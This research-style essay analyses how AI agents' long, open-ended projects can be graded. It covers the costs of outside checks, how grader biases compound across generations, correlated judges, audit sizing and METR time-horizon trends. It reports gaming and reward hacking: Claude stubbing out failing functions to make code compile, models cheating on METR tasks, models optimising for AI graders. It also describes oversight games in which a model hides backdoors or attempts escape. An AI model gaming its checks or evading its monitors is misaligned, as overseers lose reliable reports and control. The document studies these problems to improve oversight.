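Unlike comparison with existing software, a numerical target can keep rewarding improvement after an agent has passed the best human solution. Multi-step SWE gives only a pass or fail, but developers could train on the speed-up itself. The measurement usually takes little computation, although some targets need more. One SWE-Marathon task, for example, requires the agent to train a small language model that predicts unseen text to a set accuracy.

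The choice of number is the weak point. In the search project, the reported 40% improvement is an accurate measurement on the wrong questions.

### An outcome that arrives later

The strongest evidence about a practical project often comes from people using the result. Sumner merged the new Bun in May, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began running on it in mid-June. Startup on Linux became 10% faster, and Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed the change. By the time he published his account in July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed the 19 faults. This kind of evidence usually takes longer to gather, but Bun was downloaded millions of times a month, so problems had many chances to appear.

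A real outcome still needs reliable measurement. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. Their survey includes nine systems that run a whole research cycle without a person. Only one had outside validation within the cycle, and it predates agents built on language models.

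In the search project, complaints could fall after the company switches because the new system works better, or because staff have given up on it, as they gave up on asking the old one long questions. To tell which, the company would have to ask staff whether they had found what they needed.

Waiting for outcomes is also impractical because training needs so many grades. If a fair trial takes 50 staff and one month, testing 64 attempts would require 3,200 staff for a month, or the same 50 for more than five years. Developers can test a few attempts this way, or build tasks from old projects whose outcomes they already know.

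### Expert judgement alone

For some work, the only available check is an expert's opinion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents produced working code, but those researchers, who knew the questions best, rejected both results.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, the design is useful for testing a grader. The original authors know things about the problem that the agents could not have looked up, so developers could compare a model's grades with theirs. Each project would lose some of this value once published, because later models could learn its answer.

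Expert review can also overturn confident claims. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems and says they are hard to verify without experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong.

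Reviewing a major mathematical result takes too long to provide a grade during a training run. Such reviews typically take months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It withheld the proof while five physicists decided whether they were convinced, according to the Hindustan Times article.

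Reviewers also need good records. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% included the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Developers training their own agents would at least have the logs.

### Grading a long project in short pieces

Developers could divide a three-week project into pieces of a few hours, grade each one, and reward the agent as it goes, instead of grading the project as a whole. This would also provide more than one bit of feedback from a very long rollout.

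Multi-step SWE shows that this can work. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, each with its own tests and a time limit of two to four hours. An agent might write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then update it for each version up to 5.5. Every step starts from the agent's code from the previous step, and most tests also check that earlier features still work. In this example, completing every step completes the project, because the project is finished when the program meets every version's specification.

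However, an agent can earn most of the available rewards and still rarely finish a project. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. Tasks average about eight steps, so a model that passed each step independently 82% of the time would have about the same completion rate.

The Bun port shows that grading the pieces of a project can miss problems with the whole, even when the goal is clear. During the first stage, two Claude reviewers checked every line of new code and caught serious bugs. But when the stage ended, none of the program worked, and the compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner expected this because he had deliberately postponed compiling, but file-by-file approval was no evidence that the files would work together. Narrow goals also caused trouble, because when he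 asked for each component to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. The evidence that the port worked eventually came from tests of the complete program.

#### When the parts do not determine the whole

Grading in pieces fails most clearly when the agent has chosen the wrong problem. In the search project, B could give full marks for extracting questions from the log, building a better index, measuring the improvement and writing the report. No single piece contains the mistake, because each is good work if the previous one was right.

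Architecture, meaning the overall design of a system, is difficult for a different reason. A poor design may pass every test in the first week and make the third week's work impossible. To teach an agent good design, training has to give an early step credit for what happens later. If *r*ⱼ is the reward for step *j* in a project of *n* steps, the simplest way is to give step *k* the total

$$R_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_n$$

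The first step's grade now depends on the whole project, so the developers still have to wait until the project ends. Later mistakes that have nothing to do with the design also affect the grade. Grading short pieces gives quick feedback only on decisions whose consequences appear quickly.

The developers also need to know what the later steps will be. Multi-step SWE takes them from history. One task follows a database through 15 releases, so a design that can't accommodate the later ones will fail. A new internal search system has no such history, and its next year of maintenance will depend on requests that nobody has made yet. Developers could approximate that maintenance by giving several agents the finished code and plausible new requests, then measuring how often they succeed. This would test whether agents can maintain the code, but code that agents can maintain may not be what its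 human engineers need.

### Checks for the search project

The table lists the outside evidence available for each part of the search project. The times are rough assumptions.

| What needs grading | Outside check | Time | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs and answers within half a second | Tests and timing | Minutes | Whether the answers are useful |
| Short questions still work | Comparison with the old system | Minutes to hours | The long questions that already failed |
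| Long questions work better | Score on questions collected from staff | Days to collect, then minutes per attempt | Questions that staff didn't mention |
| The agent found the real cause | Interviews, then a trial | Days to months | Other changes during the trial |
| Engineers can maintain the code | Later changes to it | Months to years | Requests that nobody has made yet |
| The company should switch | Expert review, then actual use | Days to months | How the alternatives would have worked |

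The method in the third row could catch the mistake with the log. Before training starts, an engineer could spend a week asking staff which questions they had given up on, then keep those questions hidden from the agents. Every attempt could run on them automatically. The attempt that reported a 40% improvement would probably do much worse on them, while the one that reported 15% should do about as well as it reported.

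This would take about 40 hours of expert time, compared with 512 hours for an expert to judge all 64 attempts. It would not grade the code's maintainability or the final recommendation, and the engineer would think to ask only if they already suspected that the log was incomplete.

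## How do grading errors build up over generations, and what holds them down?

If each generation trained under the grading plan keeps 95% of the quality of the one before, the losses compound, and about 60% of the original quality is left after ten generations (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599).

Training does not have to lose quality with each generation, because a model that learns from scores can become better than its grader even when some of the scores are wrong. Random and systematic grading mistakes also have very different effects.

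Random mistakes mostly slow learning, as long as the grader still accepts good work more often than bad. C's successor works on new projects and gets new grades, so nothing causes the same mistakes to recur.

More grading cancels out random mistakes but makes a systematic one more certain to affect training. Suppose B accepts 90% of projects that took their test questions from the search log, but only 60% of those that collected new questions from staff. With five attempts of each kind, the log projects get more acceptances about 79% of the time. With a hundred of each, they almost always do.

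### What isolated errors teach

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the two kinds of error across 814 small reinforcement learning runs. The runs trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was the better choice only when the model was right more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions, and the test used about 750 others. The graders included the answer key, several small open models, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

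When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the student model tended to memorise it for that question only. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

One artificial grader used an arbitrary formula to accept 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern for a model to learn. After models were trained with this grader, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on the training questions, because they had memorised which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

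Correct verdicts didn't carry over much to new questions either. Even with the answer key or Sonnet as the grader, the trained models were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than an untrained model that tried each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. The graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions. But facts are an extreme case, because knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help with the capital of Chad. A sound way of choosing test questions, by contrast, is useful on many projects.

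### What a pattern of errors teaches

The results were very different when the wrong verdicts followed a pattern. Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former states whose capitals it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so it hadn't forgotten them.

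They then changed only the verdicts on those twelve training answers. With a fairly lenient grader, Llama refused 5% of questions about the capitals of former states when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. With a stricter grader, it refused 31% when none were rejected and 85% when only four were.

The judge had scored many of the rejected answers as probably correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. It rejected them because Yue and Vance had raised its threshold. At the normal setting, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold until it accepted only about 35% of answers, those it scored above 98%.

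Successes are rare in long projects, so wrongly accepted failures easily outnumber them, which creates the same pressure to be strict. The easiest response is to raise the threshold for acceptance, but this also rejects more good work, starting with the work the grader is least sure of. In the experiments with capitals, every clear blind spot appeared at a setting that forced the grader to reject at least 22% of right answers.

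The trained model could also be more extreme than its judge. The OLMo-2 judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. But the other student, Qwen2.5, usually refused questions about former-state capitals less often than its judge would have rejected the answers.

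Adding judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and students trained with this vote lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Overall, the vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did. At a looser setting it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a model at that setting.

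The usual statistics would not have revealed the problem either. Models trained by the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Compared with random rejection, the judges changed which questions the models refused but barely changed how many.

The table compares several kinds of error, most of which the researchers planted. It gives each error's effect on new questions as a share of its effect on training questions.

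| Grading error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers picked by an arbitrary formula | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

An error carries over when a model can recognise its pattern in a new question or in its own answer.

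### How far this applies to long projects

The search project has patterns of this kind. Any agent can recognise a choice between using existing records and collecting new data, and can apply a preference for one to many other projects. Report length and the presence of a results table are even easier to recognise. If B tends to mark down projects that spend their first week interviewing staff, a few such verdicts might be enough to make C stop starting projects that way. C would still be able to interview staff, just as Llama retained its knowledge of the capitals.

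The numbers probably don't apply to long work. The students were small models answering in a few words, and "I don't know" gave them an easy way to abandon a whole category. An agent on a three-week project usually has no such option. It also sees the results of its actions as it works, and these may contradict the grader. Yue and Vance also used a penalty that kept each student close to the original model. In most runs without the penalty, the students changed many more of their answers.

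The reassuring 9% is harder to apply to long projects than the alarming 98%. A wrong verdict on a factual question rewards a few words that are useless elsewhere, while one on a three-week project rewards thousands of actions, including habits that the agent will use again. Other verdicts should cancel out random errors, but an agent may complete too few projects of one kind for this to happen.

Yue and Vance also wanted to test open-ended work, starting with requests that a model could answer or refuse. But the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so there was no pattern to pass on and they trained no models. They also studied only one generation. A model that refuses to name old capitals won't necessarily reject another model's correct answers about them, and the grading plan depends on whether such errors carry over when a model goes from answering to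 grading.

### A bias passed down the chain

A simple equation shows what would happen if they did survive. Let *b* be the share of a model's verdicts that one systematic error spoils. Then

$$b_{\text{next}} = a(1-c)\,b + e$$

where *a* is transmission, meaning how strongly the error reappears in the next model's grading, *c* is the share of the error that outside checks correct before training, and *e* is new error of the same kind. The table starts with *b* at 2%, *a* at 1.2 and *e* at 1%. These values are invented for illustration.

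| Generation | No correction | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 38.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Long run | Keeps growing | 6.25% | 1.9% |

Without correction, the error passes 12% in five generations. Correcting 30% of it in each generation makes it level off at 6.25%, which is three times the starting level but no longer a runaway problem. In general, the error levels off at

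$$b_{\infty} = \frac{e}{1 - a(1-c)}$$

provided that *a*(1−*c*) is below 1. With *a* at 1.2, checks have to correct more than a sixth of the error to stop it growing indefinitely, and about 58% to hold it at the original 2%.

Transmission probably isn't constant in practice. With Llama, a judge that rejected 63% of right answers about former states produced a student that refused 91%, but one that rejected 44% produced a student that refused only 7%. If grading habits behave like this, a small bias may disappear while a large one comes to dominate. That would help developers who detect biases early, but nobody has measured *a* for any model that learned from grades and then became a grader.

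The average correction rate can also be misleading. Suppose two errors both start at 2%, and the checks remove 60% of the first and none of the second. The first stays near 2%, while the second passes 12% in five generations. Applying the average correction of 30% to both would wrongly show them leveling off at 6.25%. Over time, errors that the checks can't detect make up a growing share of those that remain.

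### Training on work that has passed a check

A similar problem affects verified synthetic data, meaning model output that a checker has accepted. One way to train on this data is to repeat rejection sampling over several generations, which in the best case improves quality quickly. The illustrative 80/20 grader multiplies the odds of good work by four each generation. If each model reproduces the mix of work it was trained on, and the grader stays equally accurate, the share of good work rises from 5% to 93% in four generations.

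Now suppose 1% of the original work is bad but looks good, such as a search project whose impressive result comes from the wrong questions, and the grader accepts 90% of this work. The other acceptance rates stay the same.

| Generation | Good | Ordinary bad work | Attractive bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 79% | 4% |
| 3 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 73% | 1% | 26% |
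| 10 | 61% | almost none | 39% |

Over the first five generations, ordinary bad work disappears and the share of good work rises almost fifteenfold. Then quality starts to fall, because the remaining bad work is the kind the grader prefers to good work. Early progress is therefore weak evidence that the loop is safe to continue. This result is again only arithmetic, and real models can also find better work that wasn't in the training set.

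The check can work without an answer key. In one experiment, Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 original attempts had agreed on. Across six combinations of model and question set, this scored on average only 0.2 points out of 100 below training with the answer key. It also preserved about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. But it did 3.4 points worse in the one case where the original model was often confidently wrong.

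Even an answer key can have systematic faults. On one set of questions, the key required such specific wording that it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Four of the six Qwen2.5 models trained with it learned to say "I don't know" to every question. Labelling data as verified therefore means little unless we know what kinds of mistakes the checker makes.

### Chains in which one failure is enough

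Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a chain in a way closer to the simple 95% picture. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The whole chain succeeds only if each step does:

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The researchers had language models play four games to estimate the steps. In each game, a model called the Guard tries to stop another, called Houdini. In Backdoor Code, for example, Houdini hides a malicious fault in a program and the Guard inspects it. They gave each model Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

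More steps can help, because each overseer then faces a smaller gap. Suppose the Guard and Houdini are evenly matched when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. Bridging that 400-point gap in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps, the chain's success rate falls to 52%, because there are more chances to fail. When Houdini has the advantage even at equal ability, a single step is best.

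With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates for a 400-point gap were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt called Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by choosing at random.

These figures are not estimates for the grading plan, because Houdini is trying to defeat the Guard, whereas C is mostly trying to complete its project, although training can teach it to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The calculation also treats each step as a complete success or failure, but one misjudged search project doesn't ruin a generation, and a later outside check can correct the error. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities would be more appropriate if a model deliberately misled its graders and a single successful deception were irreversible.

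Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and calculated the result for the chain. They note that if the steps depend on one another, errors could compound or shrink, and the recursion above allows for both.

### Checks that overrule the grader

One way to stop an error is to not let the grader make the final decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and a model judges the changes. Most of the work was contract review. The systems changed prompts, not model weights, but they show how a loop can follow a grading error.

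In one case, faulty software had marked some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. When the reviewing model correctly reported the missing clauses, the grader counted this as a mistake. The loop then corrected the supposed mistake by deleting the tax rules from the model's instructions. A bad label that would have produced one wrong score in a single evaluation therefore removed a skill from the model.

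Wahi now uses fixed checks that the model judge can't overrule. They test whether the new instructions still produce output in the required format, limit how much can change at once, and reverse any change that lowers the pass rate. Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign that the model has seen the answers. In about fifty rounds of revision, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

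This is one practitioner's account of his own system, with small test sets and no comparison with a loop that lacked the checks. The checks also have limits. In the tax error, deleting the rules raised the pass rate, so a check of the pass rate would have approved the deletion. No simple program can correct some other errors, such as the judge's ranking of a stray semicolon in one contract as more serious than an unlawful three-year term.

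For the search project, a mechanical check could run every attempt on the hidden questions collected from staff and reject any whose claimed improvement disappears. B could still grade the code and the report, but its approval could not override the rejection of the attempt that reported 40%. This would keep *c* high for the error with the log but leave it at zero for a poor system design that works well on the day of the test.

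### Graders from other developers

A developer could also ask other companies' models to grade the work, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The five-judge vote is one reason to doubt that they do, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives others. It compares 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and finds that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even when the models come from different developers and after allowing for their higher accuracy. It also finds that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Both findings are correlations among models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't establish the cause.

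Recent frontier models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

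A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For the three frontier models, this gives 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1.8.

In two other studies, larger panels added little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. On one language test, the panel was wrong on 9% of the items where all nine models agreed. Overall, it did no better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on product data for online shops and reports the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes, although that panel did outperform each of its members.

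Weaker models can add more independent evidence than another frontier model. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main test, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about safety, all eleven did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

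This suggests using other models to raise objections instead of only counting their votes. If one of them objects to the search log, B or an expert can investigate it, no matter how many graders approved the project. But agreement among graders is weak reassurance, as agreement among attempts was in the VeriHarness experiment. None of these panels judged work that took weeks.

### Updating the grader

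Developers can also revise the grader between generations, as the Qwen Team recommends. Whether this reduces a systematic error depends on where the new information comes from, since C may share B's preferences.

Rewriting the grader's instructions may not be enough either. In one of Wahi's systems, a model scored the quality of 54 code repositories. Four revisions of its instructions lowered its exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the score, with the marking criteria unchanged, raised agreement to 51.9%. Another model supplied most of the reference scores, so this improvement is only partly evidence of closer agreement with people.

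Yue and Vance suggest that before training, developers collect answers that the untrained model gives consistently or that people have confirmed, and count how many the grader rejects in each category. If the rejection rate for a category is high, training may eliminate that category. After training, developers should examine refusals by category, because the overall refusal rate won't show the loss.

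To apply this to the search project, the developers would compare how often B accepts good attempts that used the log with how often it accepts good attempts that collected new questions. If there were a large difference, they would know what to fix before C learns from it. They would still need to think of the right categories and have experts identify good attempts in each.

Using a stronger grader, where one exists, would be a simpler solution. Models trained with Sonnet as the judge never refused to name a capital they had known.

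### What an expert audit costs

Experts cannot grade every attempt, but they can check a random sample. If 1% of accepted projects were bad, the chance of choosing 299 at random and finding no bad ones would be

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

If experts review about 300 accepted projects and find that all are good, the developers can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the accepted work is bad. At 20 hours per review, this takes 6,000 hours, or 15 experts working full time for ten weeks.

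An audit takes many hours of expert work, but the number of hours doesn't depend on how many projects the grader has accepted. With 1,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each, reviewing every attempt would take 1.28 million hours. Auditing 300 attempts would take less than 0.5% of that. This is the strongest reason to think that a small amount of expert work could limit the errors in a large grading operation.

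The 20 hours per review is an assumption. At one working day each, the total would fall to 2,400 hours. If each review meant annotating every step of a three-week project, which would take 240 hours by the earlier estimate, the total would rise to 72,000. If experts found one bad project, they would have to review about 470 projects in total to support the same claim. And if they notice only half of the bad projects they review, 300 clean reviews establish a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

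The share of accepted work that is bad can also be much higher than the false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad attempts that the grader accepts. If 5% of attempts are good and the grader accepts 80% of the good ones, a false acceptance rate of 1% still makes 19% of the accepted work bad. To lower that 19% to 1%, the grader could accept only about one in 2,350 bad attempts.

Many developers could tolerate more bad work than that. If experts review 29 pieces of accepted work and find them all good, that is enough to show that at least 90% of accepted work is good. Those reviews take 580 hours. Developers could also test the false acceptance rate directly in less time. If 5% of attempts succeed, 316 attempts should include about 300 bad ones, and the grader should accept about 13 good ones. If experts review everything the grader accepts and find no bad work, the false acceptance rate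 is probably below 1%. That takes about 260 hours, plus the time to check enough rejected work to confirm that most of it is bad.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that using a model as a judge and correcting for its bias can at most halve the expert-labelled data needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Even if halved, the audit of 300 would take about 3,000 hours.

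Random samples can also miss rare kinds of work. If a systematic error affects 0.3% of accepted projects, the sample of 300 has about a 41% chance of including none of them. Experts would need about 3,000 reviews, or 60,000 hours, to establish the 1% limit separately for ten kinds of project. Developers can reduce this work by concentrating on categories where the grader's acceptance rate looks unusual, but they should also sample work on which all the graders agree, because shared errors are hardest to notice there.

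Experts should review rejected work too. In the experiment with former capitals, the damage came from eleven wrong rejections, so an audit of accepted answers would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, if B rejects the best attempt at the search project, which collected new questions and reported a 15% improvement, an expert will find it only by reviewing the rejected attempts.

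## Can this plan keep task horizons growing?

A version of the plan appears in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario whose lead author is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, models become good enough at judging things like the quality of finished work that a company can use iterated distillation on many tasks with no answer key. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, but that most people who worry about AI risks still think the worst of them are years away. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

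Much of the recent alarm followed a METR report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the report's main estimate, which is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this. It also warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

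So the evidence that shortened these forecasts comes largely from checkable work, and so do most measurements of time horizons.

### METR's latest horizons

According to a report cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continues, task horizons will pass the search project's 120 hours in less than six months.

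This projection is a little ahead of one earlier forecast and behind another. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher calculated that agents would manage a month of work (167 hours) by the end of 2027 at the recent pace, or by the end of 2029 at the long-run pace. The new figures point to the middle of 2027. Early in 2026, another METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, well above the working week projected here.

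All these numbers are rough. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original horizon paper, lists the problems in a post for METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For most of the longer tasks, METR had only estimated how long people would take.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR (2026) reports that when it revised its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so growth may have slowed slightly, or the newest change of tasks may explain the whole difference.

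Some doublings of the task horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

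Estimates of the longest task horizons are the least certain. Until November, few tasks in the suite took more than 16 hours, and METR considered estimates beyond that unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Programs score most of the tasks, so reward hacking can distort the measurement as it does training. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in the November update, but in its full title they also describe the capabilities it tracks as "getting harder to measure".

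### Why a rising horizon says little about the grader

If horizons keep doubling through 2027, we couldn't tell from that growth alone whether B had graded open-ended projects well and C had learned from the grades. We would expect the same growth if the developers had ignored open-ended work and trained C only on long tasks with good tests, such as translating existing programs.

The measurement would also miss the failure that matters most for the plan. If C learns from B to take its test questions from the search log, this won't hurt C's results on tasks that come with their own tests. Kwa adds that developers can train models on anything a program can grade. METR would therefore need more realistic tasks than the developers have, just to avoid overestimating how well models do real work.

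The tasks Kwa describes are also self-contained, and none involves interacting with a person, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. For example, the better attempt at the search project depends on talking to staff.

The November update includes some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That second task is a grading task, so it is more relevant to the plan than another doubling of the horizon would be. But philosophy is very different from engineering, and a grader of arguments has no finished product to inspect.

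### The case for continued growth

One argument for the plan is that each new model should be a better grader than the last. The experiments on self-grading partly support this, because larger models usually gained more from checking their own answers. But their gains shrank over repeated rounds, so the plan also needs a way to keep the grader improving.

Another hope is that skills learned on gradable tasks will carry over to other work. An agent that learns to plan, keep notes and question its own results by porting software might do the same in the search project, even if nobody ever graded a project like it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reports that when Dwarkesh Patel pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this, Amodei kept comparing reinforcement learning to training in the days of GPT-2, when models picked up general abilities from ordinary training on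 text. Reed finds the comparison weak and says that if the skills carried over, the companies should have produced better evidence by now.

Tasks can also become gradable because the attempts improve. Suppose the developers of the search project write a list of ten requirements. An early model meets none of them in any of its 64 attempts, so every attempt scores zero and the list can't rank them. A later model meets between two and five, so the same list can rank its attempts, although the grader hasn't changed.

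Partial progress can also be hard to see from outside. METR's employees might have rejected every AI-designed evaluation even if the designs were much better than last year's, which is a fair reason not to read too much into a result of zero. This doesn't help with the log, however, unless someone has put the source of the test questions on the list.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggests another way to keep horizons growing. Once a model can handle eight-hour tasks, a coordinating program could split much longer projects into eight-hour pieces, and horizons on well-specified tasks might then rise sharply. This approach doesn't cover work like the search project, where no single piece contains the mistake.

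Optimists can also point to history. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that steady trends in AI are the sum of many hard-won advances. Each advance looks as if it should push progress above the trend, but without them progress would have slowed. On this view, it would not be very surprising if developers found a way around the grading problem, since they have always had to overcome obstacles to keep progress on trend. A successful method of model grading might therefore only keep horizons growing at their present rate.

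### The case that models improve only where they can practise

Reed thinks automating AI research won't quickly produce systems that are good at everything, because models need practice to become good at most things and companies lack the material for that practice. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

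His objection to model grading is that AI researchers shut inside a data centre could not tell whether a new model had improved at a task they did not yet understand. They would improve its scores instead, and the scores would stop tracking the skill. As a current example, he cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

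He also makes the stronger claim that some of the evidence doesn't exist until people use the product. Nobody, including the staff, knows exactly which answers from the new search system staff will find helpful. A simulation of their reactions would contain only the model's existing predictions about them.

Reed warns that his claims are "bombastic", and I would not take the data-centre picture literally, since developers are not cut off from the world. They sell coding agents to many people, and the Qwen Team found in its experiment with engineers' replies that verdicts from such use can improve a model a lot. So I would read Reed's argument as a claim about how much outside evidence the loop needs, rather than as proof that the loop must fail. It is most persuasive for fields where agents are rarely used and results take years.

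A related complaint is that developers have to pay for training in each skill separately. Reed describes a company, Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building each training task to fix one observed failure in a frontier model. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of such companies, which teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this way of training would make no sense if AI were close to learning as people do.

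There is already some sign that models are drifting towards pleasing graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's newest model highly intelligent but poor at working out what users want, and "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". We would expect this if Reed's argument is right. But it is one reviewer's impression, and it doesn't show whether model grading caused the problem, because training on badly written tests could produce the same behaviour.

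### What each long attempt costs

Even a perfect grader would have to wait for the agent to finish, so long tasks give little feedback for the computation they use. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, in April 2026, Patel asked why this hadn't already slowed progress. He also gave a second reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had multiplied the computation they used for reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and couldn't immediately repeat that increase.

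Oxford AIGI estimates that reinforcement learning on current long tasks yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as ordinary training on text. If that ratio stayed fixed, progress would take much more computation but would not slow down over time. However, the ratio falls further as tasks get longer, which would slow progress.

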